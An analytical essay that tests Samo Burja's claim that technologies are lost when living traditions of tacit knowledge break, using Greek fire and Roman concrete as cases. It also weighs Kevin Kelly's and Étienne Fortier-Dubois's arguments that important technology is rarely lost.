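# Lost Technologies as Evidence Against Inevitable Progress: Samo Burja's Argument from Greek Fire and Roman Concrete

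## Burja's argument that progress depends on living traditions

Samo Burja, a sociologist who studies why societies flourish and decay, argues that technological progress does not sustain itself. On his account, a society keeps a technology only as long as some group of people can practise it and trains others to take over. If the training stops, the society loses the technology, even if books about it remain. Two common examples are the concrete of ancient Rome and Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets. According to Southern Cross University, the recipe for Greek fire was lost when the empire fell in 1453. If people could lose technologies this useful, today's progress could also stop or reverse.

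### The talk and the essays

Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies institutions, in 2017 (Palladium, *Digital Salon with Samo Burja*, 2020). He has also held fellowships at the Long Now Foundation, where he studied how institutions endure, and at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has promoted nanotechnology and other powerful technologies since 1987. On August 23, 2018, he gave a talk for Foresight, which he announced on the forum LessWrong as "Civilization: Institutions, Knowledge and the Future". The talk was part of a monthly series on strengthening civilization, an approach that the Foresight Institute (2018) had first discussed as a strategy for AI safety.

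The abstract for the recording of *Civilization* states Burja's thesis in general terms. Institutions and systems of production store the knowledge they need to renew themselves, and "History shows us we are not safe from institutional collapse." New technology reduces some of the risks but adds others. Burja puts his hopes in agile institutions that use both social and technical knowledge.

Neither Greek fire nor Roman concrete appears in that abstract. Burja makes the fuller argument, with historical cases, in his writing and interviews from the same years. The August 2018 draft of his book, *Great Founder Theory*, already had a chapter on traditions of knowledge, and his Long Now talk the following February, *Institutions And Intellectual Dark Matter*, covered subjects from lost Greek texts to steelmaking and chip plants. In *Samo Burja on Societal Decline*, an interview on the podcast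 The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt, not Burja, brings up Roman concrete. A reader's summary of Burja's essay *Most Knowledge Is Dark Matter We Cannot Directly Observe* lists Roman concrete under his heading of lost knowledge, but the essay itself does not use the example. Burja's written argument does not rest on either case, so they are useful mainly as tests of his thesis.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

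Burja distinguishes material technology, such as cars and reactors, from social technology, meaning designed ways of organising people, such as a code of laws, a bureaucracy or an apprenticeship. He prefers the term to "culture" because, as he put it in Clearer Thinking's *Why do civilizations collapse?* (2021), people treat cultures as flavours of the same ice cream. For Burja, modern London differs from medieval London in its social technology because it has a police force.

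Social and material technology are connected through the people who do the work. In *Intellectual dark matter*, a video for the education site Big Think, Burja argues that a failure of social technology ends in a failure of material technology. His example is the engine of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo missions. Even with the blueprints, NASA would need a major reengineering effort to make that engine today, because the thousands of subcontractors that built the parts are gone and their replacements would not work to the same tolerances. Since reengineering could still produce the engine, the Saturn V illustrates a lost process, where nobody can repeat the original method, rather than a lost capability, where nobody can get the result by any method.

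Burja counts the knowledge that blueprints leave out as part of what he calls intellectual dark matter. Astronomers infer unseen mass from galaxies that spin too fast for their visible matter alone to hold them together. His essay "Intellectual Dark Matter" argues that we can likewise infer unseen knowledge from institutions that hold together, since public knowledge alone would not keep them running. Intellectual dark matter mainly takes the form of lost knowledge, which no living person holds; proprietary knowledge, which its holders keep secret, as chipmakers do with the details of their manufacturing; and tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully put into words, so that others have to learn it by practising beside them. Burja repeatedly uses surgery as an example. He told Palladium that an extremely good surgeon outperforms a mediocre one by an order of magnitude, though he cited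 no study for the figure. He also said that some surgeons work into old age because what they know counts for more than the tremor in their hands.

Burja infers hidden knowledge from results that public knowledge cannot explain, but, as a reader pointed out beneath his post, luck or fraud would also produce such results. This objection hardly matters for an engine that flies, but it matters a good deal for an investment fund or a political adviser. Burja applies the concept to management and persuasion as readily as to machines.

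### Living, dead and lost traditions

Tacit knowledge survives, if it survives, inside what Burja calls a tradition of knowledge. In "On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge", Burja defines this as a body of knowledge that successive generations of scholars or practitioners have successfully worked on. A school of philosophy qualifies, and so does a family's way of carving toy horses, or the senior engineers' sense of how a codebase really works. He then sorts traditions by what each generation managed to hand over:

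- A living tradition has reached people who comprehend it. Cryptography is his example. The content does not have to be true, only understood.
- A dead tradition has passed on its outward forms, such as its texts, without the understanding. He gives the scholar who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as Aristotle did, and Buddhist monks who chant the instructions for meditation in place of meditating.
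- A lost tradition has passed on nothing. Many schools from China's Hundred Schools of Thought period went this way. So did the theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose ideas survive only in the words of its critics.

By these definitions, a technique can be dead even if every library has a copy of the manual, and the people who inherit the tradition may not notice the loss. Burja said on Clearer Thinking that medieval Europeans saw no fundamental break between their own society and antiquity, and that they kept the Roman title of duke even though the position had changed from an appointment to a hereditary one.

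Burja argues that texts, titles and buildings cannot show that a tradition is alive. He looks instead for chains of masters and apprentices, and compares their work for shared methods and concepts. His model is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm that he dates to 578, which has kept going by adopting sons-in-law into the family as apprentices and eventual owners. He also looks for ways of checking work against reality, such as Napoleon riding into camp unannounced to review the troops. Another sign is a way of catching errors in transmission, as when a Torah scribe restarts a whole scroll after one mistake. A living tradition should produce many teachers and, more rarely, masters who can extend or rebuild it. Burja treats borrowing from other schools as a mild warning sign, since people may import ideas because their own have stopped making sense to them.

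An outsider can apply these signs to a building firm more easily than to a school of thought. Burja considers deconstruction, the style of literary and philosophical criticism, dead in Western universities. He argues that today's professors lack the intimate knowledge that founders "such as Deleuze" had of the structures they took apart. Most histories trace deconstruction to Jacques Derrida. The slip is small, but it matters because Burja's method requires tracing lineages.

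### How a tradition dies

Burja lists the causes of a tradition's death separately, but they fit together fairly naturally as stages. The first is what he calls counterfeit understanding. A student who repeats the teacher's sentences looks much like one who understands them, and a teacher who cannot tell the two apart passes both. Standard tests make this worse because students learn the test. On Clearer Thinking, Burja claimed that almost every Chinese dynasty had to devise a new civil service examination because candidates had learned over the decades to pass the old one without acquiring the competence it was meant to detect.

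The parts of a skill that a teacher never puts into words are lost. Burja calls these parts implicit models. For example, a craftsman writing down how to make a wooden horse might record every motion of the tool but leave out the pressure, because it does not occur to him that pressure matters as much as motion.

A good student can fill such gaps in the instructions, and add to the tradition, if they have the generating principles, meaning the ways of thinking that produced the knowledge. Burja offers deductive reasoning as an example. A student without these principles can only copy, and since no generation copies perfectly, uncorrected errors accumulate.

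An institution can slow all this down, and Burja thinks a tradition needs one in the long run, but institutions bring dangers too. If there is only one school, one teacher with bad judgement can spoil a whole class of successors. Several schools could check one another's work, but coordinating them is another skill that somebody must hand down, and it raises the risk of schism. An institution that gains prestige also attracts people who want it for other purposes, and once they run it, transmission becomes an afterthought. Donors can try to prevent this by funding only the study of particular texts, but they may choose the wrong ones.

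Burja's fullest historical example is ancient science. In his account on Clearer Thinking, Hellenistic states such as Ptolemaic Egypt supported original work at places like the Library of Alexandria. Rome conquered those states and then either stopped funding this work or could no longer tell a good philosopher from a populariser. Latin readers got their science from authors such as Pliny, whom Burja compares to a writer of popular science. He told The Jim Rutt Show that copyists in a period of decline also favour what people still understand, which is why often only the opening chapters of a technical work survive. This account is plausible but very compressed. Money, taste and talent all decline together in it, and Burja does not establish which declined first.

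Burja also suggests in the essay that a society that has lost a skill may tell itself that it no longer needs it. For example, a country that has forgotten how to make swords might claim that combat now favours spears. This no doubt happens, but armies also change weapons for good reasons, and from a distance the two cases look the same. To count a case as a loss, a historian has to show that somebody still wanted the thing and could not make it.

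### The argument in premises

Put as strongly as Burja's texts allow, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced technologies work only in the hands of people who have tacit knowledge that texts and drawings do not contain.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through shared practice, so it survives only where a community of practitioners keeps training successors.
3. Such communities depend on social technology, that is, on institutions that select, pay and examine their members.
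4. Institutions degrade unless capable people repair them, and when a civilization fails, most of its institutions fail together.
5. Once the last practitioners die without successors, later people have to reinvent the technology, which may take centuries or never happen.
6. Therefore a society can lose technologies it once had, and it keeps the others only through continuing work.

Burja's argument relies mainly on the claim that technology depends on institutions. He defends this claim on Clearer Thinking by tracing how a car is made. The factory that built the car contains perhaps a hundred machines, each at least as hard to make as the car. Other factories made those machines, and the chain ends in small workshops in Germany or Japan that make 50 or 60 specialised tools a year. Hellenistic technology needed a secure Mediterranean, whereas modern technology needs global trade, so he thinks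 modern technology has more ways to fail. He says much less about the protection that size gives. A world with billions of people has more workshops, more copies of every manual and more people with a reason to relearn a skill.

The last line of the argument contains two conclusions that need different evidence. The weak conclusion is that loss is possible. A single real case of a lost capability would prove it and disprove monotonic progress, the view that humanity gains capabilities but never loses any.

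Burja holds the strong conclusion, that decay is the normal course of things and progress needs constant upkeep: "Decay is the default; entropy usually prevails." This is a claim about how often things decay, and one case is almost no evidence of that. Suppose a craft has a 99% chance of passing intact from one generation to the next. Its chance of surviving a thousand years, or about 40 generations, is 0.99 to the power of 40, roughly 67%. If the chance per generation is 90%, the figure falls to about 1.5%. A famous loss could occur at either rate. Redundancy matters just as much. Suppose two independent workshops each have a 10% chance of failing in a generation, and either can retrain the other. The craft then dies only if both fail in the same generation, which has a 1% chance, so its chance of lasting a thousand years is again about 67%. Burja's premise that institutions fail together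 is important because a general collapse would destroy both workshops in the same generation.

Burja offers little evidence of how often such losses happen. The notice for a later salon, Foresight Institute's *Long Lived Institutions*, gives the number of distinct dark ages in recorded history as 12 or more. On Clearer Thinking, Burja guessed that there were about ten in Eurasia alone, including the collapse of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean and the fall of Rome. Neither count comes with a criterion for what makes a dark age. Both count collapsed societies, but a society can lose its cities and still keep technologies such as the plough. Burja also cites an estimate that no complete work survives for 94% of the Greek and Roman authors known by name. That is a terrible loss of books, but on his own theory books are only the outward form of a tradition.

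Burja also tries to shift the burden of proof. He told Clearer Thinking that every past civilization has eventually failed, so anyone who thinks ours will not needs an extraordinary argument. This has some force as a point about how long a particular society will last, but it is weaker as a point about technology, which has advanced over the long run despite those failures. In the same conversation, Burja allows that progress may hold overall and still suffer setbacks. He also describes his scenarios of decline as "arguments about plausibility" and not necessarily about likelihood, which is much more cautious than the essay.

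Even if the strong conclusion is true, how alarming it is depends on who maintains the traditions. Bread baking would die out within a generation or two if everyone stopped training bakers, but nobody worries about this because people who want bread pay for the training without thinking about it. Burja's pessimism therefore also depends on his claim that institutions able to maintain traditions are scarce, which he makes in *Great Founder Theory*, where one chapter is titled "Functional Institutions are the Exception". One could test this claim by listing the technologies a society had at some date and counting how many of them later people wanted but could not make. *We rarely lose technology*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that the count is low.

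## What was lost with Greek fire and Roman concrete

Greek fire and Roman concrete fell out of use in very different circumstances. The Byzantine state kept Greek fire secret from nearly everyone, while Roman authors described concrete in books that anyone could copy, some of which survive.

### A weapon that needed several crafts

Byzantine crews pumped Greek fire through a bronze tube, called a siphon, at the bow of a warship and lit it as it left the nozzle. The liquid stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. The chronicler Theophanes credited the weapon to Kallinikos, an architect who had fled Syria, and described how it destroyed an Arab fleet in about 673. But Theophanes also mentioned ships with siphons a year or two before that, so Kallinikos may only have improved the weapon, as Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides (2026) point out in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon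 in the Eastern Roman empire*.

Earlier scholars suspected that Greek fire contained saltpetre, as gunpowder does, or quicklime. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that it was petroleum. There is no evidence of gunpowder in the western world before the fourteenth century, and a tenth-century Byzantine manual lists sources of crude oil north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus. The makers probably added resin to thicken the oil.

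Greek fire worked only at short range, in a calm sea and with a favourable wind. Arab crews learned to keep their distance and to protect their ships with hides soaked in vinegar.

Emperor Constantine VII wrote that an angel had revealed Greek fire to the first Christian emperor and that no other nation must ever learn to make it. The historian Alex Roland, quoted in Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost*, argues that the Byzantines protected the secret by dividing it. Shipwrights built the hulls, smiths made the cauldrons, bronze workers made the siphons, and chemists in the main arsenal brewed the liquid. Trained crews fired it, possibly without ever meeting any of these craftsmen.

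In 814 the Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a supply of the liquid, but no source records that they ever used them. World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire* infers that the apparatus was too complex for them. That may be right, but the Bulgars fought mainly on land and had little use for a ship's weapon. The Arabs are a better test because they had war fleets, petroleum and special troops who threw burning oil. They captured a fire ship intact in 827 but never copied the siphon and kept to pots and catapults. They had the device and a suitable fuel, so they probably lacked the skill, as Burja's premise about tacit knowledge predicts.

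Dividing a secret among five crafts makes it harder to steal but easier to lose, because the weapon is gone once any one craft dies out. Suppose each craft has a 99% chance of passing intact to the next generation. Over the 20 or so generations from the 670s to the 1180s, a single craft would have about an 82% chance of surviving, but the chance that all five survived would be only about 37%. The crafts of the chemists and siphon crews were the most likely to die out because they depended on the state's demand for this one weapon, while shipwrights and smiths had other customers.

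### When and why the Byzantines stopped using it

Sources disagree on whether the recipe lasted until the empire fell in 1453. According to Gizmodo, the Byzantines had lost it by 1204, when the Fourth Crusade sacked Constantinople, "if not long before". The evidence favours the earlier date for the loss of the working weapon. The princess Anna Komnene described its use against a Pisan fleet near Rhodes in 1099, and Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides say it was used until at least the 1180s. In 1203 the crusaders' fleet attacked Constantinople, the kind of emergency in which the weapon had been useful before. The defenders sent improvised fireships, and no report confirms that they used Greek fire.

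Western writers kept mentioning Greek fire after that, but they used the name for any incendiary. The Byzantine state could have held the secret until 1453 at the latest, but there is no good evidence that it could still make the weapon in the two and a half centuries before then.

Historians have offered three explanations for the loss of Greek fire. The first is that the secret stopped being passed on. In Gizmodo's version, only the imperial dynasty and a family called Lampros knew the whole secret, until coups and murders cut the succession. Modern scholars consider the story about the Lampros family implausible. The fleet also kept Greek fire from the 670s to the 1180s, even though usurpers overthrew many emperors in that time, so the working knowledge must have been in the arsenal and on the ships more than in the palace.

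The second explanation is that the empire lost access to its oil. The third is that it lost its navy, since it largely disarmed in the two decades before 1204. Naval decline explains the most with the fewest assumptions. Even if some chemist still knew the recipe, it accounts for the absence of Greek fire in 1203 and would have ended the training of new crews. But no surviving document settles the matter, and the three causes could easily have worked together. A state that cannot pay for warships would also struggle to protect distant oil wells or pay specialists. Later, gunpowder weapons gave people less reason to revive the siphon.

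### What a reconstruction recovered

In 2002 Haldon led an attempt to build the weapon for a television programme. He started from a design that he and Maurice Byrne had published in 1977, in which a brazier heated oil in a sealed bronze tank, a pump added pressure, and a valve released the oil to a swivelling nozzle. Even with modern welding, the team could not seal the tank well enough to hold the pressure, so they put the pump between the tank and the nozzle instead. They used light crude oil from the Black Sea region, mixed with wood resin. The full-size device threw flames up to 15 metres, at temperatures above 1,000 °C.

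The test showed that materials available to the Byzantines were enough to make a weapon that matches the descriptions fairly well. It could not show that the Byzantines built theirs the same way, and the change to the pump is a reason for doubt. The original process is therefore still lost, although modern flamethrowers and napalm have long done the same job. The Byzantines lost the ability to spray burning oil, but it is much less clear that humanity did, because the ability was never unique to Byzantium. Chinese records mention a double-piston pump that sprayed burning naphtha in 919, nearly three centuries before the Byzantine weapon disappears from the record.

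### Concrete that sets under water

Roman builders made concrete from lumps of rock or brick bound with a mortar of lime and volcanic ash. They used it for foundations, aqueducts, vaults and harbour piers. They began by burning limestone (calcium carbonate, CaCO₃) in a kiln, which drove off carbon dioxide and left quicklime (CaO). Quicklime reacts with water, giving off a lot of heat, and becomes slaked lime:

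CaO + H₂O → Ca(OH)₂

Plain lime mortar hardens as the slaked lime takes up carbon dioxide from the air and turns back into calcium carbonate:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Plain lime mortar hardens slowly by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, so it does not work for a pier that has to harden under the sea. Volcanic ash makes this possible because its reactive silica and alumina combine with lime and water to form calcium-aluminium-silicate-hydrate (C-A-S-H), a binder that hardens without air. Engineers call such ashes pozzolans, after Pozzuoli on the Bay of Naples.

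Concrete was common trade knowledge across the Roman Empire, and it was also written down. The architect Vitruvius described it in the first century BC, in a book that survives. He and the later author Pliny the Elder distinguished two kinds of volcanic ash, one from pits near Rome and one from the Bay of Naples, according to *Discovery of a Roman Quarry for Pozzolanic aggregates in the Euganean Hills* (2026). They also required pure white limestone. For buildings on land, Vitruvius gave a ratio of one part lime to three parts ash. Popular accounts often miss these written sources. Krzyzanowski (2025), in *What We Choose to Remember*, writes that the Romans did not record the precise formulation in detail, or that the records did not survive.

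### Whether Vitruvius left out a step

A group led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks that Vitruvius's recipe for Roman concrete, as usually read, lists every ingredient but leaves out something important about how they were mixed. On that reading, builders slaked the lime first and then mixed the wet paste with ash. The group argues that builders often used a method it calls hot mixing, in which they mixed dry quicklime with the ash and added water afterwards, so that slaking released heat inside the mortar.

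*Hot mixing* (Seymour, Maragh and colleagues, 2023) studied mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. The mortar contained small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had attributed to poor mixing or badly burned limestone. The lumps had calcium-rich cores, reaction rims and forms of calcium carbonate that suggested they had formed at high temperature with little water. The group proposed that the lumps repair the concrete. When a crack runs through a lump, water would dissolve some of its calcium and deposit it as calcite, filling the crack.

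To test this, they mixed modern Portland cement, fly ash, sand and water, and added quicklime to some batches at 7.5% to 15% by mass. They cast cylinders 10 cm wide and 10 cm high, cured them under water for 28 days, split them lengthwise and set the halves back together with a gap of about 0.5 mm. Ordinary concrete can heal cracks by itself only up to about 0.2 mm. They then ran water through the cracks for 30 days. The flow typically began at 10 to 30 litres an hour. In the samples with quicklime, it fell almost to zero within one to three weeks, and calcite filled the cracks, while the control without lime lumps did not seal.

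The experiment supports the repair mechanism but provides less evidence about Roman concrete itself. The mix was modern cement with fresh lime, while the lime in a Roman wall has had centuries to react with the air. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that this reaction could compete with the healing, though they expect the lumps' large surface area to help offset it.

Better evidence that Romans mixed concrete this way came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 buried a building site during construction. Ellie Vaserman, James Weaver, Masic and colleagues published their study of the site in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. According to MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*, they found intact fragments of quicklime already mixed with ash in a dry pile, and isotope measurements distinguished this lime from lime that had been slaked first. It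 is hard to think of another reason to put quicklime in a dry mortar mix, so at least one crew was hot mixing. The Conversation's *A 2,000-year-old building site reveals the raw ingredients for ancient Roman concrete* (2025) cautions that it is hard to tell how widespread the method was.

Masic has given two explanations for the conflict with Vitruvius. One is that readers have misunderstood Vitruvius, since he also mentions heat during mixing. According to the 2023 paper, Vitruvius also used different Latin words for soaking lime for plaster (*macerata*) and for lime in structures (*extincta*). The other explanation, which Archaeology Magazine's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed* reports, is that the technique changed in the century between the book and the eruption. Masic founded Dmat, a company that applies lessons from Roman concrete to modern products, so he has a commercial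 interest in the subject.

Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026) doubt that hot mixing was general practice. In *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, they examined a sample from a second-century AD latrine at Hadrian's Villa. Its lime lumps looked similar to those from Privernum, but they found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They think it more likely that the kiln burned some of the limestone incompletely, the builders only partly slaked some of the lime, and the lumps slowly absorbed carbon dioxide. They also found that the main binder was calcite rather than C-A-S-H, and estimated about two parts ash to one of lime, where Vitruvius gives three to one. A single sample does not overturn the finding at Pompeii, and Roman builders probably used more than one method.

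The dispute matters for Burja's argument because concrete is an excellent example of a text outliving the understanding behind it if hot mixing made the concrete last and readers of Vitruvius could not recover the method. But if any competent mix of lime and ash does nearly as well, medieval readers were missing very little. The evidence leans towards the second view, because self-repair is not unique to Roman concrete. *Nanolime dispersions as active agents in self-healing lime mortars* reports that researchers have found the same kind of calcite filling cracks in Byzantine monuments from the eleventh to thirteenth centuries and in a historic mosque in Morocco.

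Some of the strength of Roman concrete came from a slow reaction with seawater, which no master could have taught an apprentice. Jackson and colleagues (2017) studied Roman harbour concrete and found crystals of aluminous tobermorite, a rare mineral that does not occur in conventional concrete. It grew, together with a mineral called phillipsite, as seawater seeped through the piers and reacted with the volcanic ash. Pliny had noticed the result and called such piers "impregnable to the waves and every day stronger." The builders chose ingredients that allowed this reaction, but most of it took place over the centuries after they had finished.

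### How far concrete disappeared

Roman mortar was at its best from the first to the third century AD, according to *Investigations into Roman Mortar from Sucidava, Romania* (2026). Large concrete projects became rare in western Europe as the western empire broke up, and medieval masons mostly built with stone, brick and ordinary lime mortar. Pozzolans remained in use in some places, however. *Scanning Mortars to Understand the Past and Plan the Future* includes a pozzolanic mortar from Hagia Sophia in Thessaloniki, a church that historians usually date to the seventh or eighth century. Byzantine builders also used crushed brick in place of volcanic ash, as the Romans had done where ash was scarce.

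Falling demand probably explains much of the decline. Emperors and cities had paid for harbours, baths and aqueducts that used large amounts of concrete, and early medieval rulers in the west built far fewer of them. Supply must have become harder too. *Early exploitation of Neapolitan pozzolan (pulvis puteolana) in the Roman theatre* (Dilaria, Secco and colleagues, 2023) traced ash from the Bay of Naples to Aquileia, at the head of the Adriatic. Moving heavy powder that far makes sense when ships already sail the route and there is a large buyer. Without both, even a builder who knew Vitruvius's instructions would have used local sand.

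Vitruvius's text was available for most of this time. Scribes were copying it by around 800, and printers issued it in the 1480s. No large revival of concrete followed either event. This fits Burja's claim that books alone do not preserve a technique, but it fits a lack of demand for concrete equally well.

When John Smeaton needed mortar that would set in the sea, to build a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks off Plymouth, he developed it fairly quickly. In 1756 he tested limes from different parts of Britain and found that the ones that hardened under water came from limestone containing clay. He combined such a lime with volcanic ash imported from Civitavecchia, the port north of Rome. People in Italy were evidently still digging up and exporting this ingredient of Roman concrete.

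Smeaton's observation about clay mattered more in the long run than the Italian ash. Clay supplies the silica and alumina that the Romans got from volcanic ash, so a manufacturer can burn limestone and clay together instead of using ash. Joseph Aspdin patented such a product as Portland cement in 1824, and later makers fired it at higher temperatures to produce the much stronger cement used today. Europeans could therefore make concrete that sets under water again, but they used a different process. The exact Roman process is still partly lost, as the argument over hot mixing shows.

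### Why surviving buildings mislead

The common claim that Roman concrete was better than ours is open to survivorship bias, because scientists can sample only the Roman structures that survived. The University of Utah's *How seawater strengthens ancient Roman concrete* (2017) contrasts modern marine structures that crumble within decades with Roman piers that have lasted 2,000 years. Suppose the Romans built 10,000 concrete structures and each had a 0.3% chance of destruction every year. The average structure would last about 330 years, and about 33 would still be standing after 1,900 years. Anyone who saw only those 33 would badly overestimate how well the Romans typically built.

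Some Roman buildings were badly made. Pliny complained that buildings in Rome collapsed mainly because builders stole the lime and laid stones without proper mortar. Maintenance also helped some buildings survive. The Pantheon became a church in 609, and its users have had reason to look after it ever since.

Modern concrete is also used differently. Concrete resists crushing well but cracks easily when pulled or bent. Roman builders therefore made walls thick and used arches and domes, which keep most of the material under compression. Modern builders put steel bars inside, which allows thin floors, long beams and towers, but the steel swells as it rusts and splits the concrete from within. Zhu and colleagues describe this corrosion as the main durability problem in modern structures, and they warn that the survival of Roman concrete does not imply that it is superior under all conditions.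 The slow reaction with carbon dioxide that strengthened the latrine they studied would harm a reinforced beam, because it removes the alkalinity that protects steel from rust.

### How well the two cases fit Burja's account

Greek fire fits Burja's theory well. A small number of people knew how to make and use it, they learned on the job, a single state employed them, and the weapon vanished at about the time that state let its navy collapse. It also comes close to counting as a real loss, since the defenders of Constantinople in 1203 had every reason to want it. It is unknown whether they lacked the recipe or only the ships and crews, but the difference is small on Burja's theory, because a weapon that nobody is training to use is already being lost. However, few technologies depend on a secret that one government has deliberately split up, so we can infer little from Greek fire about the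 risk to crafts that thousands of people practise openly.

Roman concrete fits Burja's argument less well than Greek fire does. A medieval monk who copied Vitruvius without mixing mortar belonged to what Burja calls a dead tradition, but builders in Thessaloniki and ash diggers in Italy kept parts of the same tradition alive. Historians have not found a medieval builder who wanted Roman concrete, had the money and the ash, and failed to make it. Until they do, falling demand and broken supply lines explain the gap in its use at least as well as lost knowledge does.

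## The opposing view that important technology is rarely lost

Two famous cases cannot show how often societies lose technologies. Writers who have tried to count the losses find very few and conclude that technology tends to accumulate even when the societies that use it collapse.

### Kelly's claim that tools never die out

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, argues that kinds of technology do not go extinct the way animal species do. He made the case in *Immortal Technologies*, a post on his blog The Technium that CogDogBlog's *Not One Tech Extinction* (2011) dates to 2006. He counted a technology as surviving only if someone still made new examples of it. He took a page of farm tools from an 1898 mail-order catalogue, expecting tools such as hand-powered corn shellers to be especially hard to find, and found newly made versions of every item for sale. Even stone tools pass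 his test, since about 5,000 American hobbyists chip more than a million new spear and arrow points a year.

By 2011 Kelly was telling American public radio that "no species of technology" had ever gone globally extinct. According to KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), the science journalist Robert Krulwich replied that he could find a counterexample in half an hour. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam cars and six pages of another old catalogue, and failed. He then asked listeners for help and put three of their suggestions to Kelly:

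- the corvus, a spiked boarding bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships
- the ferrite cores that served as memory in early computers and jukeboxes
- radium suppositories

Kelly answered with gangplanks, ferrite cores that manufacturers now make for other uses, and modern radioactive devices for treating the rectum, and Krulwich conceded. In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, also on The Technium, Kelly acknowledges that the dispute may be "a game of semantics."

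If a gangplank counts as a surviving corvus, then a modern flamethrower counts as surviving Greek fire, yet Kelly's first post listed Greek fire among the few real losses. He also listed the quipu, the knotted cords on which Inca officials kept accounts. His test is a reasonable way to find out whether people can still get a result, but a poor way to tell whether anyone can repeat the original process. The catalogue also came from a country that has grown much richer and more populous since 1898, so it cannot show what happens to technology during a decline.

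Kelly makes a more careful claim in The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, that societies very rarely give up a working technology without replacing it with something better. He names four exceptions: Greek fire, the Antikythera mechanism (a geared Greek device for predicting eclipses and the positions of the planets), a medical encyclopedia by the Persian physician al-Razi, and firearms in Japan. The last two are weak exceptions, which helps his case. Arabic manuscripts of al-Razi's book survive, and Japanese lords kept stocks of guns through the two centuries when Kelly says they gave them up.

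Kelly attributes the rarity of losses partly to modularity. He borrows a fable from the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers who each assemble watches from 1,000 parts. One adds part after part, and any interruption makes the unfinished watch fall apart. The other builds stable groups of ten parts. If each step carries a 1% risk of interruption, the first watchmaker finishes a watch only about 43 times in a million attempts, while the second finishes a group about 90% of the time. Kelly thinks technology is built the second way, so a shock can only set it back to the last stable layer.

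Burja thinks the same dependence of one machine on another creates more ways to fail. The fable supports Kelly only if the lower layers can work without the upper ones. Kelly puts farming beneath industry, and for most of history farming did work without it. But today's farms need diesel, synthetic fertiliser and spare parts, so a serious industrial failure would disrupt farming too.

### Whether people lose only what they stop wanting

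In the Progress Forum essay *We rarely lose technology*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois sorts the famous examples by how each supposedly disappeared. Many are not real cases of lost technology. Archimedes' heat ray almost certainly never worked, and a Dutch engineer's scheme for storing a film in 8 kilobytes would have broken the known limits on data compression. Silphium, a prized Roman seasoning and medicine, was a plant, not a technology. Stradivari's violins took great skill, but probably no secret technique. Some lone inventors did die without sharing real secrets, such as Girolamo Segato, who hardened human remains into something like stone and destroyed his notes shortly before his death. The remaining examples are a few military secrets and a few materials whose original recipes are unknown, though modern makers can produce something similar.

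Fortier-Dubois says the list is short because people document important technology or leave objects that others can take apart and copy. He thinks a society that loses a technology for good has usually stopped caring about it. He accepts that small, isolated groups lose useful skills, but doubts that this happens to a civilization as large and inventive as ours.

The weak point is the phrase "stopped caring", which Fortier-Dubois applies even to people after the fall of Rome, arguing that they had more pressing concerns. But a town that cannot afford to repair its aqueduct still wants water. If poverty and disorder count as not caring, the phrase just describes decline, and no collapse could count against the theory. Burja's warning that societies pass off lost abilities as changes of purpose applies here too. The better test, as with Roman concrete, is whether somebody wanted the technology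 and could pay for it but still failed to get it.

*Technically Lost*, a survey of lost innovations in the newsletter criticalmaas, describes how the Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested citrus fruit on sick sailors, and by 1799 the navy had made the cure standard. In 1860 it replaced lemon juice with an ineffective substitute, and nobody worked out the mistake until the early 1900s. The navy was rich and literate, and it badly wanted healthy crews. But nobody yet knew about vitamin C, so one sour juice seemed as good as another, and steamships had shortened voyages enough to hide the error. In Burja's terms, the navy had inherited a dead tradition, because it kept the ration without understanding why the original cure worked.

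Damascus steel is a harder case for both sides. Smiths in the Middle East forged these wavy-patterned blades from an Indian steel called wootz. Production had stopped by the early 1900s, although people were still interested in the steel. Michael Faraday was analysing wootz in 1819 to learn what made it special. *Technically Lost* reports that nobody can reliably reproduce the steel today, partly because the original ores, which contained traces of vanadium and other metals, ran out. That is probably too pessimistic, since the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made closely matching blades in the 1990s by controlling such traces. If the ore was the cause, a master could have trained his apprentices perfectly and still seen the pattern disappear when the ore came from a different mine. Burja could answer that smiths who understood why the steel worked would have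 looked for new ore, but no smith of the time knew enough chemistry to understand this.

### Grades of loss

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for very different conditions. *Technically Lost* offers a scale:

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never existed, or never worked | Archimedes' heat ray |
| 0 | In use, but its supply chain or tacit knowledge would be easy to break | |
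| 1 | Obsolete, but people still make and use it | Oxcarts |
| 2 | Nobody makes it, but restarting would be trivial | Old computer operating systems |
| 3 | People understand the theory, but have lost the tacit knowledge and the factories | F-1 rocket engine |
| 4 | Lost, then rediscovered | Mayan rubber, the scurvy cure |
| 5 | Original method unknown, but later technology does the job as well | Greek fire |
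| 6 | A necessary raw material has run out | |
| 7 | Nobody knows how to produce it | Segato's petrified bodies |
| 8 | Nobody remembers that it existed | |

The F-1's placement is inferred from the definitions, because the survey discusses the engine with other modern rediscoveries. Damascus steel appears under both grades 4 and 5. The survey does not grade the Antikythera mechanism, but the device fits best in grade 4. Divers found it in a shipwreck in 1901, and modern builders have made many working replicas, including one in Lego. Gearing of similar complexity does not reappear in the surviving evidence until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, about 1,400 years later. Simpler geared calendars survive from Byzantium and the Islamic world, so the craft declined drastically but was not completely lost.

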